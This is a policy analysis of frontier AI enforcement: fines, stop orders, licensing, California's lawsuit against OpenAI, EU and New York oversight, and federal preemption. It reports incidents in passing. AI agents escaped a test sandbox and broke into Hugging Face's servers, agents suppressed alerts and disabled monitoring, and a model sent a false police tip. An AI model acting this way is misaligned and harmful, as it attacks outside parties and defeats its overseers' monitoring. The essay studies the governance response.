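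The EU's maximum fine of $600 million can deter Alder from skipping the test, which would gain it $100 million, only if the chance of paying the fine is above one in six. At 10 percent, the expected fine falls to $60 million, and skipping the test is profitable again. The AI Office's staffing may therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

A daily penalty suits this kind of breach because it grows with the length of the head start. Alder gains about $3.3 million for each day it releases early. If it has a 25 percent chance of paying, the penalty would have to be four times the gain, or about $13.3 million a day, to cancel it out. A penalty of $1 million a day would total $30 million for the month, with an expected cost of $7.5 million.

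The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of their turnover is less than €15 million. Birch, with $30 million in revenue, could in theory owe about half its annual revenue. Cedar has no revenue, so a fine based only on turnover would be zero. European fines must be proportionate, so Birch and Alder would probably both pay far less than the maximum. The table is therefore probably too pessimistic for Alder.

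#### What the arithmetic leaves out

Companies don't always decide this way, and the table omits several costs. A proven breach could lose Alder customers, particularly hospitals, banks and governments that have to justify their choice of supplier. It could also make engineers leave or lead a company harmed by the breach to sue. These losses might easily exceed $1 million, so a small fine can still have some effect by establishing publicly that Alder broke a promise.

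But reputation is an unreliable deterrent. It depends on people noticing the breach and caring about it, and customers may care more about having the best model. If every large developer has had an embarrassing incident, customers can't switch to one with a clean record.

New York triples the maximum fine to $3 million after the first violation. That is still a small expense for Alder, but a second finding of a violation might persuade a legislature to raise the fines or a judge to order the company to stop. Such an order can cost far more than a fine, because a month's delay cancels the $100 million gain.

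The calculation also excludes harm to other people. A fine just high enough to cancel Alder's profit would stop a company that was certain to gain from skipping the test, but it wouldn't compensate anyone if the untested model caused $1 billion in damage. For this reason, the case for percentage fines seems fairly strong, even if regulators rarely impose the maximum.

### Orders that stop conduct

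#### Restricting or recalling a model

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can also demand safeguards after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It may discuss the problem with the developer first, and can make any promises the developer offers then binding. A developer that ignores an order risks the 3 percent fine.

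A stop order has an advantage over a fine because it makes the dangerous model unavailable. A developer can pay a fine and leave the product unchanged. The order also threatens the sales the developer wanted from an early release.

However, a European order has limited reach. Alder could withdraw a model in Paris and keep selling it in Texas, or keep using it to write code at its own offices. Alder also can't take back copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Companies that built products on the model would lose it, perhaps overnight, although they had done nothing wrong. The power to withdraw a model would not have stopped OpenAI's tests in July, since the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was not on sale.

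American senators have debated a similar measure, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Requesting proof puts the burden on the company that has the information. But "reasonable steps" is as open to argument as "appropriate safeguards", so the secretary could approve or block almost anything, and decisions could change with the officeholder.

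#### Licences

ControlAI's proposal would require a licence before a large training run, and other proposals would require one before release. Either way, the developer has to apply first, so the regulator doesn't have to catch a bad model in use. An unlicensed training run is also relatively easy to detect, since it needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity.

A licence before training would cover a model that is never sold, including one like the research model in the July incident. But because the model wouldn't exist yet, the regulator could examine little beyond the developer's security, staff and test plans. In practice, a training licence is a check on the developer's safety process, backed by the power to refuse permission to train. A licence before release lets the regulator test the finished model, but the developer may already have been using it in-house for months.

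Delay is the main cost. If Alder applies for licences for three major models a year and each review takes a month, it loses $300 million, half the maximum EU fine, even if all three models are safe. Society may lose less, because some of Alder's customers would use a rival's model in the meantime. Still, patients and businesses lose something when a useful model arrives late, and the wait hurts a newcomer with one product more than a company with ten.

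An understaffed regulator could also take six months over a one-month review, and officials could refuse licences for reasons other than safety. ARI raises this second concern when it complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal would reduce these risks. But lawmakers would have to decide whether a missed deadline should approve a model nobody has checked or make the developer wait because the agency is slow. For models near a dangerous capability threshold, making the developer wait seems less bad.

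#### An emergency order that expires

ARI would let the government stop dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a judge to extend it and explained why. On the figures above, a three-day delay would cost Alder about $10 million, which is small enough for an official to act on a serious warning without waiting for certainty.

Seventy-two hours may be too short to understand an incident. OpenAI had missed the meaning of its own warning signs for weeks. A judge who hears the case on the third day will have little evidence and may defer to the agency, which would weaken the safeguard. An agency could also issue one order after another to avoid court, unless the statute requires new evidence for each one.

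An emergency stop order only helps if someone tells the government in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so an order on the first day could have cut it short. But OpenAI didn't know that its tests were the cause until the attack was over. An emergency power therefore has to come with duties to monitor and report quickly, which the state laws mostly lack.

ARI's design still looks like the most useful addition to the American laws, because a mistaken stop order would do little harm. Fines would still suit violations such as a missing report or a late document, where there is no activity to stop.

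### The Midas Project's complaints

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against OpenAI's intentions, and that the company had not put them in place.

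OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It based its judgement of the model's abilities on indirect tests and the opinions of its own experts. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, but told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI had a respectable defence based on wording it had written itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would be an easy improvement. A developer would then have to write down any exception before relying on it.

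The Midas Project complained again in September about OpenAI's Astra models. Neither complaint could force a decision, because a private group can't sue under the penalty section. Such a group can only ask the attorney general to act, and the attorney general doesn't have to reply.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in brought a quicker response from state officials. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (24 August 2026). Fifteen states also jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Pennsylvania announcement says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but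 OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. The mistake matters because consumer law is easier to apply to a product than to a company's private tests.

California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

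California's main allegations are that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the state's investigation. In the complaint, the California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, highlights the obstruction claim. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

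#### Why the state used older laws

The caption cites two laws, neither written for AI. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state sue to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. A factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke is the traditional example.

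SB 53 doesn't appear in the caption or in a list of the state's claims in Vinyas (2026), *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The state could have relied on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. According to Vinyas, the state used the nuisance law as that other law instead.

There are several likely reasons. California's emergency office had already told legislators that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, so a claim that OpenAI illegally failed to report it would have contradicted another part of the state government. A claim about the framework would have required a specific published promise that OpenAI had broken, and the "internal policies" in the complaint may not be part of the framework.

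The older laws are also easier to use against misleading statements. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove only that the public was likely to be misled, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The statement doesn't have to concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and that law's good-faith exemption doesn't apply.

The biggest difference is probably in the remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. In this case the state wants an injunction against the practices, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money that OpenAI gained unfairly and the surrender of profits. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Vinyas. (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that the state wants "monetary damages", but the caption asks for penalties and court orders.)

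The penalties alone are unlikely to be the reason to sue under the older law. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), while 80 violations of SB 53 could cost up to $80 million. The older law would produce a larger sum only if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached, as in the Johnson & Johnson case.

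This does not prove that OpenAI complied with SB 53, and the state could still bring a separate claim. But SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, was apparently less useful to California's attorney general for changing how a frontier developer tests its models than a general business law and a nuisance statute from 1872. OpenAI seems to agree that SB 53 has a gap. In August it asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

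In 2025, when OpenAI was changing its corporate structure, California Attorney General Bonta also obtained concessions on the use of its charitable assets and a commitment to prioritise safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The state had this influence only because OpenAI began as a charity, so it wouldn't have it over most other developers.

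#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He told Boone that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

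Part of this is true, as the incidents at Anthropic and AISI show. OpenAI also reported many of the facts that the state now uses against it. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites, he notes, OpenAI's later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If disclosure leads to a lawsuit, other companies may look less hard for problems or publish less.

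The figure of 80 should be read as cautiously as a count of near misses. It has no denominator, and "lost control" could describe anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta called that attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which suggests the incidents are more alike than anyone has shown.

OpenAI can also argue that there is no continuing nuisance for a court to end, since it has changed its testing. California courts have been fairly open to nuisance claims about dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was harmful. In that case, though, the paint was still on the walls, while OpenAI can say it has repaired the sandbox. The state will answer that OpenAI keeps building more capable models and that the other incidents show a pattern.

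"Everyone does it" is a weaker argument, because a practice can be common in an industry and still be careless, particularly when it endangers outsiders who never agreed to the tests. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta objects that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI also had its own warning in May.

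It is also not clear that the state singled OpenAI out. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta said in September that his office was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be normal for a prosecutor to sue the company with the most serious known incident first. If no other case follows, OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out will look stronger.

How much credit OpenAI deserves for its openness could depend on whether the accusation of obstruction is true. A company can publish long reports and still withhold the documents needed to check them. It can also have legitimate reasons to resist an overbroad subpoena, such as protecting security details or customers' secrets. A judge who sees the correspondence will be able to tell which happened here.

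#### What a court could order

Vinyas calls the orders California seeks somewhat underspecified. Other states' requests range from disclosing incidents to stopping new development and evaluation until outsiders verify the safeguards. Those states mostly treat the incidents as evidence that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's users, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims.

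A court order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, like a framework that promises appropriate safeguards. A judge would need to order something more exact, such as a ban on internet connections without a signed entry in a register, and would probably need an expert to check compliance. The court would then be writing a safety process for one company, with less technical help than a regulator has and no power over the company's rivals.

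Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. To get one, the state would have to show early on that it was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order would.

### The EU inquiry

The European Commission's November request for more information from OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that a company is still testing. If it doesn't, the Commission might not be able to use its powers to impose fines and order recalls in this case.

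Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so on that wording OpenAI's unreleased research model falls outside the Act. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant to run its test in a closed environment. It would be odd to call the test "real-world" only because the agents got out of the sandbox and entered other people's servers, though the owners of those servers might argue otherwise.

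Article 55 supports the opposite conclusion, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from the models' "development" as well as their sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and count later changes as part of the same model. If the research model came from the same training run as something OpenAI already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that it was a version of a regulated model, but that argument fails if OpenAI trained it separately and never sold it.

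The Act may apply more easily to Anthropic's less serious case. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, was already on sale, so the exclusion for testing before release would not apply. The Commission would still have to show that the model posed a systemic risk and that Anthropic had broken a related duty, and one false tip is weak grounds for a 3 percent fine.

Article 55 seems best read as covering tests of models already on the market, and perhaps of their close relatives, but not of a wholly separate model that stays in-house. That would leave out some of the most dangerous work a developer does. Amending Article 2 to cover this work would be more honest than stretching the word "market". Meanwhile, information requests are useful even if no fine follows, because the answers may show how OpenAI's research model was related to its products.

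### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November, four days before California sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on one of the laws that California used, but the plaintiffs write that "Defendants must be stopped" and target the development of frontier AI itself.

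The plaintiffs list incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. They also quote the companies' leaders on what more capable systems could do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In a November filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies are knowingly building something they can't control and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

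The quotations make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. But a warning about future systems isn't an admission that today's business practices are illegal. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) finds the evidence that AI systems have evaded safety controls credible but the claims about human extinction speculative. A judge may well draw the same distinction.

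Unlike the attorney general, the four nonprofits suing under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge. This requirement has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision helps them somewhat, because it let a doctors' association count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy as a loss. The nonprofits would still have to connect their own spending to what each of the five companies did.

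Even if the plaintiffs overcome that obstacle, the court may hesitate to halt an industry under a law about business practices, and judges often leave such choices to legislators. An order against these companies also wouldn't bind foreign developers or a new American company such as Cedar. The plaintiffs could reply that legislators have had years to act and that a dangerous business can't defend itself by pointing to competitors.

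A court would be more likely to grant a narrower order, such as one barring a company from testing hacking agents until it has shown that the test environment is closed. The incidents in the complaint directly support that request, and the judge would not have to decide how likely AI is to end the world.

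## Dividing authority between states, national governments and the European Union

The effect of a safety law depends partly on which government enforces it. The San Francisco court hearing California's case against OpenAI could change how OpenAI tests its models, but it couldn't write a rule for OpenAI's rivals, study secret intelligence about who is trying to steal the model weights, or take a model off sale in Paris.

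### What an enforcer needs

A lawyer can see that Alder missed a deadline, but judging whether its hacking test was any good takes someone who has built such tests. Few state governments employ people like that. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a survey of state technology officials in which 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly manage their own government's use of AI, but a state regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

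An enforcer also needs leverage over the company. California has the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the EU has a large market, and the US federal government controls exports. None of the three has much leverage over a foreign laboratory that posts its weights for free download and sells nothing locally, and a state that fined such a laboratory might never collect the money.

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. But state enforcement is probably too slow to respond to an emergency. California sued OpenAI almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and an AI agent can act much faster than a state can investigate.

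Political pressure can also influence which cases enforcers pursue. An elected attorney general may choose the case that will get the most publicity, and an appointed regulator may drop one because a governor or president wants it dropped. With several enforcers, pressure on one is less likely to end a case, but companies have to answer the same questions several times.

| Regulator | Main powers | Advantage | Weakness |
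|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Can use general laws as well as SB 53 | Mostly acts after the harm; holds elected office |
| New York's AI office | Registration, incident reports, rulemaking | Can clarify a duty before anyone breaks it | New and small; can't sue over a broken framework |
| A federal agency | Voluntary testing, unless Congress adds more | Secret intelligence and national reach | A president can change its priorities quickly |
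| EU AI Office | Information requests, model tests, fines, recalls | The strongest legal powers of the four | Few staff; belongs to the Commission, which also handles trade disputes with Washington |

California divides authority between its attorney general and its emergency office, which have not always agreed. The attorney general sued over a break-in that the emergency office had considered not reportable.

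### New York's office

New York has put its AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), inside the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers and already receives reports of their cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. He became deputy director in September, so DIGIT has started with expertise in compliance rather than in testing models.

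DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, each developer files a disclosure statement with its business names, its offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

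A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the Act gives DIGIT no stated ground for rejecting a complete statement. The penalty for not filing is also small, at $1,000 a day, compared with the roughly $55 million a day that Alder takes in on annual revenue of $20 billion.

Developers also pay DIGIT's running costs in proportionate shares. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, at $1.5 million each. A company that refused to register for a year would still owe its $1.5 million, plus $365,000 in penalties. This funding protects DIGIT from a legislature that wants to deny it money, and because payment is compulsory, a developer can't withhold its share in protest.

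DIGIT can penalise a missing or false disclosure statement, but only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework or failing to report an incident. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, and was still hiring for it. The arrangement depends on the two offices communicating, but the Act requires DIGIT only to consider sending incident reports to the attorney general.

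DIGIT has an advantage over a prosecutor because it can make rules, which could help honest companies as well as the state. It could also share what it learns with other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. That would suit a state that wants early warnings but can't afford its own office.

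New York and California may soon go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second act that would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing resources AI companies use. In September, Governor Newsom ordered California officials to speed up work on a system for independent audits of AI models.

### Federal policy in December 2026

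The federal government has no frontier AI statute, opposes those the states have passed, and has intervened in model releases anyway.

Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department created the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

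A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order, so StateScoop is wrong to describe the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws stay fully enforceable unless a court strikes them down or Congress displaces them. A developer that stopped filing in California because of the order would risk fines.

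In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. The next month Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring government review of models before release. The order it issued in June instead lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, now has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

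The government's other actions that month left developers much less choice. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

These actions are hard to reconcile with the case against state law. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". But Alder's lawyers can more easily plan a release around SB 53, which they can read in advance, than around a phone call from Washington, whose criteria they can't see.

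#### The task force in court

Colorado passed a law requiring companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions that unfairly disadvantaged protected groups. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. This was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, in breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

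The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Its argument against Colorado would be of little use against these laws, since neither requires anything about race or sex. The department would also have trouble claiming that federal law already displaces them, because there is no federal frontier AI law. And the administration might find it awkward to argue in court that companies shouldn't have to report incidents that the White House told them in October to report.

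### Three designs for preemption

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law, and how much state law it displaces matters as much as the accompanying federal duties.

Under *full preemption*, states lose their power to regulate a subject, even if the federal rules are weaker. A *federal floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed. Under *equivalence*, which is ARI's design, state duties remain law, but a company can satisfy one by meeting a federal duty that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective.

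Suppose Congress required developers to report safety incidents to a federal agency and used the same definition of an incident as the states.

| Design | Federal deadline of 48 hours | Federal deadline of 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full preemption | One federal report | One federal report; New York and Illinois lose their 72-hour rule |
| Federal floor | A federal report and three state reports | The same four reports, with New York's and Illinois's still due in 72 hours |
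| Equivalence | One federal report satisfies all three states | The federal report satisfies California's 15-day rule; New York and Illinois still get theirs in 72 hours |

Equivalence looks the best of the three in principle, because it removes duplicate filings without letting Congress replace a strong duty with a weak one. If a later administration extended the federal deadline to 30 days, the state deadlines would apply again without a new law. But federal and state rules can be hard to compare, since a federal rule might have a shorter deadline but cover fewer kinds of incident. Unless the statute says who decides whether such a rule is "at least as protective", the question will take years of lawsuits to settle.

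New York already has a way for developers to meet its reporting rule by following a federal one. DIGIT may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer then complies with New York's rule if it follows the federal rule and sends DIGIT a copy of the report. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal rule gets weaker. Congress could copy this arrangement, though it would probably want a federal official to compare the rules.

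#### What the proposals would do to state law

In June, a bipartisan pair of House members proposed a blunter approach in a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If such a bar began in January 2027, Illinois's audits could not start in 2028 as planned. The lawsuit against OpenAI might survive because it relies on an 1872 nuisance law that doesn't target AI development. It is unclear whether a duty to publish a report at release "targets development".

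The draft is apparently the Great American AI Act. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it the same month, and it was still a discussion draft in mid-November. It would also give CAISI $100 million a year. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Congress therefore hasn't settled which agency would be in charge either.

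Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a blueprint for federal legislation in 2026. A year earlier, they had disagreed about what Congress should provide before states lose their power to regulate. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support preemption of state laws on frontier models as part of a national framework. That month, OpenAI suggested that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government should get relief from state rules, which would have replaced a binding duty with a voluntary one. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium but accepted that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace state laws. OpenAI's position later shifted, and by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

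ARI sets the strictest conditions for preempting state law. In its earlier paper, it opposed any preemption unless federal standards were mandatory, independently checked and not written by developers alone. Even then, it would let Congress displace state law only for a specific task, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. Its later blueprint gives states more freedom by letting them exceed the federal minimum. The proposed system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

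The three state laws are close copies so far. Governor Hochul insisted on aligning New York's with California's after complaining that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A developer could reasonably object to facing a federal regulator and possibly fifty state ones, but that objection would be much stronger if RAISE 2.0 and its equivalents elsewhere made the laws diverge.

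State attorneys general want federal rules without losing their own powers. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* that a bipartisan group asked Congress in September to regulate AI safety. James had earlier joined another bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state safeguards. The two positions are compatible if Congress sets minimum standards that states can exceed, but not if it fully preempts state law.

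### Constitutional objections to forced disclosure

The leading test of whether a state can make AI companies disclose information is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in federal court in December 2025, days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, which is encouraging for California but is not a final ruling that the law is constitutional. By spring 2026, the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

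#### Trade secrets

The US Constitution requires a government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

This argument is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The RAISE Act requires developers to describe and justify each redaction and to keep the full text for five years. AB 2013 has no such exception, so SB 53 could survive even if California loses the xAI case on this point.

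#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits what a government can force people to say. Courts are more willing to uphold laws that require a business to state plain facts about its product, such as the languages a model supports. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, partly because the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested subjects. An AI developer could claim that its view of what makes a model catastrophic is the same kind of opinion.

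California can reply that a framework describes the company's own procedures. SB 53 doesn't require developers to declare that AI is dangerous, and the leading companies were publishing frameworks before they had to. California seems to have the better argument for most of the law. The required summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge because they involve judgement. If a court struck down that requirement, the public would lose some of the most useful information. Confidential reports to a regulator should be easier to defend than public ones.

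#### Interstate commerce

US states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or place a clearly excessive burden on interstate trade. A developer could argue that it can't build a separate model for New York, so New York's rules in effect regulate the whole country.

The states have a strong reply in a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on selling meat from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The frontier laws also treat local and outside companies alike, and New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. But several justices were willing to weigh the burden on the national market against the local benefit, so a state limit on a developer's computing power would be less certain to survive a challenge than a reporting requirement.

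### One release in four capitals

Suppose Alder releases a new model on 1 March 2028, sells it in all four jurisdictions and has signed the European code. If the laws haven't changed by then, these documents are due.

| | Sacramento | Albany | Springfield | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years, and a share of DIGIT's costs | Disclosure statement | Notice within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
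| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published, with an annual audit | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only if needed |
| At release | Public report with risk summaries | The same | The same | Confidential model report, before the sale |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months | The same | The same | Covered in the framework and model report where relevant |

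Most of these requirements overlap, so one published framework and one release report can serve all three states. New York accepts a section of a longer document, such as the technical description companies usually publish with a model. The European filings take more work because they cover more risks, including harmful manipulation.

If Alder used a single framework for California and the EU, the document it publishes under SB 53 would contain its European promises about manipulation, and California might try to fine it if it broke them. A cautious lawyer would keep two documents, so the overlap between the laws gives Alder a reason to tell the American public less than it tells the EU.

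Suppose that on 6 March Alder finds good evidence that the model deceived the company's monitors and broke into a supplier's servers. Alder confirms this on 9 March, and the event meets every legal definition. Alder must report to New York and Illinois by 9 March and to the AI Office by 11 March. Its report to California is due on 21 March, or on 24 March if "discovery" means confirmation. Illinois requires a report to two agencies, so Alder has five recipients in all.

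These deadlines differ but don't conflict. Alder can write one report by 9 March, send it to everyone and add the details that the EU requires. New York and Illinois have in effect set the deadline for the whole country, which the White House objects to, but for Alder this only means sending an email two weeks earlier than it otherwise would have to.

A real conflict is more likely to come from Washington. Suppose the Commerce Department issued a directive like the one in June 2026, barring foreigners from using Alder's new model. The European Commission could still demand access for its own testers and fine Alder up to $600 million for refusing. Alder could not obey both, and preemption wouldn't help, because Congress can displace a New York statute but not a European one. The June directive evidently allowed exceptions or didn't last, since the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's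 Mythos 5 by September. Alder would have to ask Washington for similar treatment and might have to keep the model out of Europe until it got an answer.

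## Evidence on whether process rules reduce harm

Alder's filings in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield and Brussels are worth the effort only if they make a disaster less likely. Nobody can measure that for AI yet, because the oldest of the three state laws has been in force for less than a year. But food processors, chemical plants and ordinary employers have worked under similar rules since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to measure their effects.

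### When planning rules should work

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when a government should require companies to plan instead of prescribing a result or a technology. If officials can easily measure the harm, they should regulate the result. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, officials can work out which equipment everyone should use. Planning rules suit cases where the harm is hard to measure and the companies differ or keep changing, as with meat plants. An inspector can't see or smell bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left, and no single machine would suit every plant.

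Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, cite related research suggesting that planning rules are also more likely to be the cheapest option when the size of the risk is uncertain. Frontier AI meets this condition, because nobody is sure how large its risks are.

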